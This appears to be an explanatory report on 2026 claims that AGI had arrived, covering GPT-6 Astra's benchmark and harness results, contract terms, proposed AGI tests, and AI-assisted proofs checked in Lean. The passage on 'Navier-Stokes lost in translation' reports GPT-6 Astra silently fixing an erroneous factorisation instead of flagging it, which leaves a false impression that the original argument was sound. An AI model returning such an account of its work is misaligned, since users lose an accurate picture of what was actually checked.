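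The question behind the 76% figure was about a method, not a date, so the figure doesn't show that researchers think AGI is far away, though people often cite it that way. A respondent could have expected a new idea to produce AGI within ten years, or have given scaling a 20% chance and called that unlikely. It was also unclear what counted as a current approach, because training models to reason at length was just becoming common.

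In a larger survey in late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues did ask about dates. They received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, about 15% of those they contacted. The median date for human-level AI was 2047, as mentioned above, which was 13 years sooner than the 2060 median from a similar survey only a year before.

The Forecasting Research Institute began publishing results from a more recent panel in November 2025. Its more than 300 members include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people who work in the AI industry. They typically gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's model solved one ten months later. The panel had apparently expected a much longer wait, though one early success doesn't prove that 60% was wrong. The institute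 questions the same people repeatedly, so it can track how their views change, whereas the AAAI's 76% reflects its respondents' views before o3 was on sale.

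## GPT-6 Astra, 2026: "the AGI era" and who may verify it

The professors who argued in *Nature* that AGI existed changed nobody's legal rights, but OpenAI could have cut off part of Microsoft's access to its technology by declaring AGI before April 2026. The terms allowing this had gone by 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had arrived. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived, but did not present this as a personal opinion.

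### A contract that depended on AGI

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the companies' wording about AGI from July 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI and OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. For years, Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's Charter publicly defined AGI in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, but Willison points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition.

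In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems were able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition still left room for argument, because a system might be able to earn $100 billion years before it actually did.

OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by the company. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first. It would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, whether or not AGI had been verified.

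OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early finding that AGI had been reached, and Microsoft mostly from a late one, although Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI. These opposed interests are useful because they give each company a reason to examine the other's evidence closely. Webmind and Integral AI had no partner that would lose money if people believed their claims.

Little else about the panel is public. OpenAI's announcement doesn't name any members or explain who would choose them, what evidence they would see or how they would reach a verdict. In February 2026 the companies said that the "contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, but they did not publish it. If it was still the $100 billion threshold, the panel would have been judging a business forecast and would have needed expertise in accounting more than in psychology. The panel also seems to have had no power to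 consider whether AGI had been reached until OpenAI declared it, since its job was to verify that declaration.

On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison and the technology site The Verge both read this as the end of the AGI clause. OpenAI's staff could then talk about AGI without starting a legal process, and apparently nobody had a duty to check what they said.

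No regulator certifies AGI either. The American review of models before release is voluntary, and Europe has no such review (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

### What Brockman, Altman and Huang said

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said "we're into the AGI era now" but would not tie this to one model. He expected OpenAI to cross "most people's AGI threshold" somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one. At the launch briefing he said that people looking back in a couple of years might date AGI to Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether the model qualified. Horne (2026) noted in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI was not officially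 calling it AGI.

In a podcast interview that Sources' *Trailer* scheduled for 1 September, Sam Altman called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. He still thought it was "sort of" here, or close, but said that declaring it would have no significance. Twenty months earlier he had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", which suggests that he once found the term clear enough.

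On 6 September Huang wrote on X, "AGI has arrived". He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe had built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and who had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Huang also mentioned the next 400,000 Nvidia processors in the post. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts this as Huang's third declaration of AGI. In March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he left that test out in September.

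Neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, as the AGI Society observed in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The Next Web reports that Brockman used one of OpenAI's descriptions, though, "generally smarter than humans", which is too vague to test. Speaking to Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI meant, and smarter at what.

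Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term but thought OpenAI had to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

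On the day of Huang's post, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay arguing that no laboratory could control and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His commercial reasons for writing it were less obvious, and the essay is more believable than an advertisement as evidence that the models are powerful. It does not show that they are general, because narrower systems can also be dangerous.

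### What investors made of it

On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while those of CoreWeave, a data-centre company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that share prices reflect too many things to be a good guide. He prefers real interest rates, the return lenders earn after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to real rates.

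Real rates had risen three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributed some of this to spending on data centres. Astra hardly moved real rates. Investors apparently did not expect economic growth to surge soon, but they could still have considered Astra AGI. A machine that matched people at most tasks might be expensive to run, or businesses might take years to reorganise around it.

### ARC-AGI-3: 99.9% or 62.7%?

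The best evidence for the claim came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number humans took, so a player who wins by trying everything scores badly. Leading models had scored about 1% six months earlier.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests on games that the organisation doesn't fully publish, using two harnesses. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward whatever notes the model chooses to write from one move to the next. The other, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, uses features of OpenAI's own service. It also preserves the reasoning, hidden from users, that the model produces before each move, and condenses the record of a game when it gets too long, so that the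 model can still use its earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had argued for the adapter's settings in July, before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeatedly had to work out the same game. The official harness deleted Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had access to its past moves but not the plan behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead of cutting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

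OpenAI trains its models to work with these settings and uses the same settings in its products. A person who forgot every plan after each move would also play badly, but that would not be a fair test of their intelligence.

ARC Prize wants one plain interface so that it can compare models from different companies. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. That seems reasonable, since an adult with a very poor memory and a notebook learns to take better notes, and the standard harness gives Astra a notebook.

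In the bottom row of the table, reasoning was switched off, so there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of the gain may therefore have come from a fuller record of the game rather than from preserved reasoning. Strands Agents, which makes similar software, reports that its own harness raised the score of another model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%. If a model that nobody hailed as AGI can clear the games with better software, clearing them doesn't set Astra apart.

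The 99.9% score better reflects what customers can get Astra to do, because the adapter uses documented features that any developer can switch on, but the 62.7% score is the one to compare with other models. OpenAI's launch table instead put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had repeated this comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

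ARC Prize says humans can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public ones. Astra may therefore have beaten the average tester even on the standard harness, though its score and the testers' average come from different sets of games. On 96% of levels, Astra with the adapter needed fewer actions than the median person who finished the level.

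ARC Prize nevertheless wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had warned that a top score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games test only a narrow range of skills, and they have fixed rules and definite goals, which jobs seldom have.

### Mathematics, office work and an overall index

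The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, includes results from many other tests.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench (multi-step business workflows) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
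| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

Astra's most impressive result is on FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded, but it is weak evidence of how well the model does ordinary work. The computer and workplace tests are closer to the Charter's definition, which Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides into two requirements. The system has to be capable across many kinds of work and do that work without a person directing each step. On OSWorld, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. On AutomationBench, it more than doubled Sol's score but still scored below 50%. OpenAI's table includes no human scores, so it doesn't show whether office workers would have done better.

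Astra scored almost the same as Sol, and lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on the index that the independent testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra also did worse than Sol on the company's test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, which is the closest to a direct test of the Charter's definition. Astra made far fewer false statements on a test of knowledge, with a hallucination rate of 51% compared with Sol's 92%.

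A flat index can't refute the claim that Astra was AGI, because a model doesn't have to improve on its predecessor to be AGI. But if Astra was AGI with a score of 61.2, it is hard to see why Sol, with 60.9, and Fable 5.1, with 65.7, were not.

### Scores that changed after the launch

OpenAI published its launch post shortly after 2 p.m. on 3 September, withdrew it, and put it back later that afternoon. It first told Fortune that the cause was a software bug, then that it was an internet outage, and then that it was something it could not disclose but was unrelated to the scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post and found that several scores had changed.

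| Score | First version | Changed to | Latest version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Astra, false statements (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, recent software vulnerabilities | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

The first three changes made Astra look better, either directly or by comparison, and the last made it look worse. OpenAI also raised two Anthropic scores on a health test. It told Fortune that scores on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made corrections to give its "best estimate of available model performance".

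Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford University, suspected "benchmaxxing", or repeating a test under different conditions to get a higher score. They complained that OpenAI's system card did not give the number of questions in its test for false statements. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes, because companies are often still adjusting the model and the harness in the last days before launch. He wanted companies to explain what had changed whenever they revised a score.

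One of the changes was to Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, which OpenAI gave as 98.6% in a draft for journalists and then published as 99.9%. ARC Prize's results show that the first is the adapter's score at maximum effort and the second is its score at high effort. OpenAI states in the post that it reports the best score at any effort, which explains the change. The rule is flattering, but OpenAI disclosed it, and the difference is tiny.

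All four scores in the table have returned to their original values, so it would be unfair to call the current post's figures inflated. But many people read the post on the first day, when Astra's rate of false statements appeared to be half what it is now. Without the archived copies, outsiders would have had trouble proving that the post had changed.

### Seventy years of proposed tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs the field's conferences and journal, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed since Turing's in 1950. It conceded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

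The comparison shows that few of the classic tests had been given to Astra. The society relied on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's test and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain by how they built it. An outside body tested Astra directly on ARC-AGI-3. Nobody seems to have tried Astra on three other proposed tests, which would need a robot or a long trial: making coffee in an unfamiliar house (the Coffee Test), earning a degree (the Robot Student Test) and doing ordinary paid jobs (Nilsson's Employment Test). A tally of passes and failures would be misleading, because it would count older models' results as Astra's and untried tests as failures.

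The society also warned against crediting one model with another's work. OpenAI disclosed a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem that same month, but a more capable internal model had found it, and Astra only helped formalise and check it.

Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a test that he had agreed with an opponent. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

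- **Tasks for ordinary adults.** Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write an accurate short biography or obituary; learn almost any new video game within hours.
- **Tasks for experts.** Write a persuasive legal brief without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a customer who isn't a programmer.
- **Tasks at the limits of human ability.** Write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar; make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize; turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

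If AI can do eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Using an entirely separate system for each task would not count, but developers may adapt a system to each task within reason. The two men must agree on the judges, who may take months and consult anyone they like. This procedure is more clearly specified than anything OpenAI and Microsoft published about their panel.

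The threshold of eight tasks is very high. A system that could do everything on the list that ordinary adults and experts can do would score six, so it would also have to complete two of the four hardest tasks. Roytburg describes the whole list as things a well-educated adult can do, though most well-educated adults could not do all of them. But Marcus and Brundage claim only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, so a system that scored six could still be AGI.

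The judges have apparently not ruled on any of the tasks, but Astra's results are relevant to at least two. The ARC-AGI-3 games resemble the video-game task, though they are much simpler than most commercial games. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof resembles the task of formalising proofs, but the test suggested in the rules covers 20 papers from different areas and allows no failures.

### Was Brockman right?

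A good argument for Brockman's claim starts with the range of tasks Astra could do. It solved very hard mathematics problems, operated office software through the screen, and worked out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people needed. When ARC Prize let it run its own code during the games, it wrote a program to solve a maze, then others to handle combat and moving guards. These results are hard to reconcile with earlier sceptics' argument that models only repeat what they have practised.

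Memory is the obvious gap, as it was for GPT-5. Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories inside the model or writes them down, as long as it can learn and adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues would not count such notes as memory. But if AGI is about what a system can get done, Brockman has the better argument, because an employer doesn't care where an assistant keeps last week's instructions as long as it remembers them. He still needs evidence that notes work over months, which a game doesn't provide.

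Forrester at least wrote down its criteria in advance. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools, and it expected the first of four stages between 2026 and 2030. It judges that Astra has reached that stage, though what Astra learns "dies with the run". But the first stage requires a system to work only within a specific domain and under close supervision. It is odd to call such a system general, and a closely supervised system is nearly the opposite of the "highly autonomous" systems in OpenAI's Charter.

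The strongest case against Brockman uses the Charter's definition of AGI. A system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work, with little supervision, should do better than Astra's 41.4% on business workflows, and should not do worse than its predecessor on a test of 44 occupations. Marcus similarly said, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), that Astra had made important advances in areas such as programming, but that there was no evidence it had the general abilities AGI requires. Walsh told Information Age he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but because an eight-year-old can also do some things that a professor can't, this is a weak objection by itself.

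Halperin said he had asked an AI to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and it succeeded, but he had to "sit there babysitting it for three hours". He was using the previous model, GPT-5.6, so his example doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would do.

Brockman's claim therefore looks premature by his own company's Charter. It fits the looser definition in the *Nature* essay much better, but the professors thought earlier models already met it, so by that definition Astra can't have marked the arrival of AGI. A definition based on learning unfamiliar tasks would distinguish Astra more clearly, at least from Sol. ARC Prize has such a definition and built a test around it, but declined to call Astra AGI.

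### New tests and forecasts

Live Science reported that OpenAI later abandoned the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The testers meanwhile changed their methods. ARC Prize decided to publish a separate, clearly labelled score for each harness from then on, so readers can tell which one a company is quoting. It is also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself or produce open-ended innovations. According to The Next Web, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index with harder tasks and more private test sets, which it says are meant to prevent gaming.

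Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote of Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Halperin, who also thinks AGI has not arrived, told Roytburg he expects the next five years to resemble the dot-com boom, but "twice as fast and twice as hard". He had helped run a survey of groups ranging from ordinary people to AI researchers, and most expected AI to add about half a percentage point to economic growth. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, have talked of growth of 5%, 10% or more.

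## Mathematical proofs, 2025–2026: extraordinary claims that could be checked

Disagreements about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI were mostly about definitions and test conditions. In the same few months, AI companies made mathematical claims that had seemed about as unlikely as AGI, but outsiders could check them, sometimes within a day. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, some forecasters had expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproved until 2035. In October 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050, but a mathematician and an AI model proved it the next month.

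### Ten "unsolved" problems that people had already solved

A year earlier, OpenAI had embarrassed itself over much less famous problems. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a public list of them. Bloom marks a problem "open" if he doesn't know of a solution.

In October 2025 OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-5 to find a published solution to every Erdős problem marked open. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a mathematician searching old papers has to guess which words another author used, whereas GPT-5 could start from the problem itself. On 12 October Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the "Sparks" paper at Microsoft and now worked for OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "solved" one problem by discovering that someone else had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke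 then reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, dropped the qualification and wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had only found papers he hadn't known about. Weil's post was gone by 20 October, when eWeek published *Math-etic! GPT-5’s Math ‘Breakthrough’ Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025). The Decoder reported that the researchers admitted their mistake. Bloom could correct them quickly because he knew what his own label meant and anybody could read the old papers.

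GPT-5 was still useful, since it found solutions in the literature that the list's maintainer had missed. Tao thought such searches were the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

Other people repeated the mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts that on Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI solution to Problem 333. A few hours later someone noticed that Erdős had settled it in 1977. By 4 January Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had a solution to Problem 728 from a newer model, GPT-5.2 Pro, and nobody could find an earlier solution.

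On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. The company published the proof with comments by nine mathematicians who had checked it. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a top journal "without any hesitation".

### How a computer checks a proof

Barreto also had a computer check the proof of Problem 728. A computer can't tell whether a proof is new, but it can tell whether it is valid. Most of the AI results of 2026 used Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Here is a complete example, which says that two even numbers add up to an even number:

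```
theorem even_sum (a b m n : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * m) (hb : b = 2 * n) :
    a + b = 2 * (m + n) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that, for whole numbers a, b, m and n, if a is twice m and b is twice n, then a + b is twice m + n. The last line is the proof. The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces a with 2m and b with 2n, which leaves 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) to prove. `Nat.mul_add`, a rule that Lean already has a proof of, multiplies out the right-hand side. Both sides are now identical, so Lean accepts the proof. Without `hb`, the sides would not match and Lean would report an error.

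A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. As *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains, a proof that passes establishes its statement even if nobody reads it. A kernel could have a bug, so programmers have written several others in different languages. Lean's developers point out in a 2026 presentation that disagreements between two kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone.

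An author could also smuggle in an assumption. Lean lets people write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and a list of problems from the American Institute of Mathematics includes this line:

```
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

To claim the result, someone has to replace the file's last word with a proof. According to Lean's package directory, a tool called comparator checks that a submitted solution contains the same statement as the original file and uses only permitted axioms, the basic assumptions of the logic.

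People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal definition of "prime" accidentally included all odd numbers, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. The proof would be valid, but it would not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

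A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that a written proof of the same theorem is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean an argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Astra instead corrected the factors and returned a valid proof, so an author who checked only that Lean accepted it would have thought the original argument was sound.

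### Two Olympiad scores, graded differently

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so people had to grade them. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that the IMO certified Google's score, while OpenAI relied on former medallists to grade its model's proofs.

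OpenAI chose the graders, which is a weakness, but it also published the proofs, so any competent mathematician could check them. Outsiders couldn't check the conditions the model worked under, including whether it had kept to the time limit without help, or tell how specialised OpenAI's and Google's systems were. A commenter on *google and openai get 2025 imo gold* thought OpenAI's model might have needed less preparation for contests than Google's, which would make it better evidence of general ability.

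OpenAI announced its score on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony, and Google waited until 21 July. The organisers had reportedly asked AI companies to wait a week so that the students got the attention. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote pointedly that his company had waited until the official graders had finished and the students had received their acclaim. Noam Brown of OpenAI answered that the one organiser he had spoken to had asked OpenAI only to wait until the ceremony was over, which it did. The complaint was about courtesy, and nobody showed that either score was wrong.

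### Navier–Stokes: 88 hours to a proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a smooth flow does not always stay smooth.

OpenAI said on a call with reporters that it had solved Navier-Stokes, which led to the headline of Stan (2026), *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. OpenAI then posted a paper and about 230,000 lines of Lean code. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* called the code the most important part because readers no longer had to trust the company about the mathematics.

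OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the search. On 1 September, staff heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. Some groups of AI agents tried to prove that fluid flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about fluids without friction in about 50 hours. The staff moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them that solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of roughly 10,000 agents had the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start. Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version of the proof.

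OpenAI disclosed that the agents working on Navier–Stokes had sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, or pieces of text. It put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The company said little about the model except that it was much more capable than Astra.

In OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest. Some mathematicians care more about the version without a force, but the official rules accept a proof of either. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted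 a proof of the version without a force.

The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the theorem almost at once, but the written paper still needs ordinary peer review. Bastounis and colleagues found that one estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives where the Lean code needs five, and that another step in the code follows a different argument from the paper's. They accept that the theorem is correct and don't say that the paper is wrong.

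A Lean check can't establish who deserves the credit either. Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster announced that he and Alpöge had solved several related problems, partly with OpenAI's models. He appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, though it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Both groups relied on a method by the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa that combines an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down.

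In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. It had not verified about half the manuscripts. Liu records that within days three had been withdrawn over a sign error and fourteen had been revised. Lean would have rejected any proof that depended on a sign error.

### The Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines, checked in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, which Marc Geddes had hoped to prove by machine in 2004, is about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, zeta equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½.

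Mathematicians had good reason to distrust announcements about the Riemann hypothesis. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, who had won the Fields Medal and the Abel Prize, presented a five-page proof. The next day, Gizmodo's *Mathematicians Skeptical of Supposed Million-Dollar Proof* quoted a specialist who called it "incorrect, or at best far from complete". People listened to Atiyah because of his reputation, but his argument failed.

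On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a four-page note and more than 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. He had worked with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude. *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (Head Topics, 2026) summarises his account that serious work began on 6 October and the breakthrough came on 15 November. Alpöge chose the direction, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had not yet mastered some of the mathematics.

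The next day the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its mathematics library, certified the proof. *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reprints their statement. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and several kernels accepted the proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy that couldn't run any malicious code hidden in the original.

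Alpöge had not written the formal statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it 20 months earlier, and experts in number theory had vetted it. This removed the most likely way for a valid Lean proof to prove the wrong thing.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it had not assumed the hypothesis. One independent checker accepted the proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, some complete rechecks were still running on 22 November.

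Such checks can overcome a very low prior probability. Suppose the odds that Alpöge had a correct proof were 1 to 999, the same as for the unknown startup in the earlier example, whose claim was still probably false after it passed one hard test. If a false proof would pass all of these checks one time in a million, the odds after the checks would be about 1,000 to 1 in favour of Alpöge's proof.

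Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before the announcement. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* reports that Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and denied any connection. The proof's validity doesn't depend on whether he published it to raise the share price.

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

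### One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

On 2 December 2026 Google DeepMind posted two papers on number theory, one of which proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. Quanta Magazine's *Probability and Number Theory Collide — in a Moment* (2023) gives the example of adding the square root of −5 to the whole numbers, which lets 6 factor as both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). A structure called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and the conjecture predicts how often each kind of class group occurs.

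Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work using an internal version of Google's Gemini 4. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided them, and a computer checked the main theorems. Because of that check, readers can accept those theorems now, although the papers were only three days old on 5 December. Pagano and a colleague had previously proved a decades-old conjecture in a neighbouring area, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Crack a Simple but Stubborn Class of Equations* (2022). His guidance therefore makes the result weaker evidence of what the agents could have done alone.

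### A public proof from a secret model

Outsiders can't use the models behind these three results. That would be a serious objection to a benchmark score, but a proof contains everything needed to check it. Lean's output is the same whoever or whatever produced the proof.

The claim that an AI produced the proof needs other evidence. The charity behind Zach could have passed off a person's work as a machine's, and in principle a company could do the same with a theorem. In the Riemann case this is very hard to believe, because a person writing 100 lines a day would need about 475 years to write the Lean code. The code's length doesn't show that the machine also had the main ideas, and readers depend on Alpöge's note to learn where those came from. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought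 that Alpöge had played a central part and compared him to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

### Mathematics and general intelligence

These proofs are even stronger evidence than Astra's results that language models don't just repeat what they have practised. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in one of OpenAI's October results, on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, but at first glance he thought the full proof was "completely different", according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

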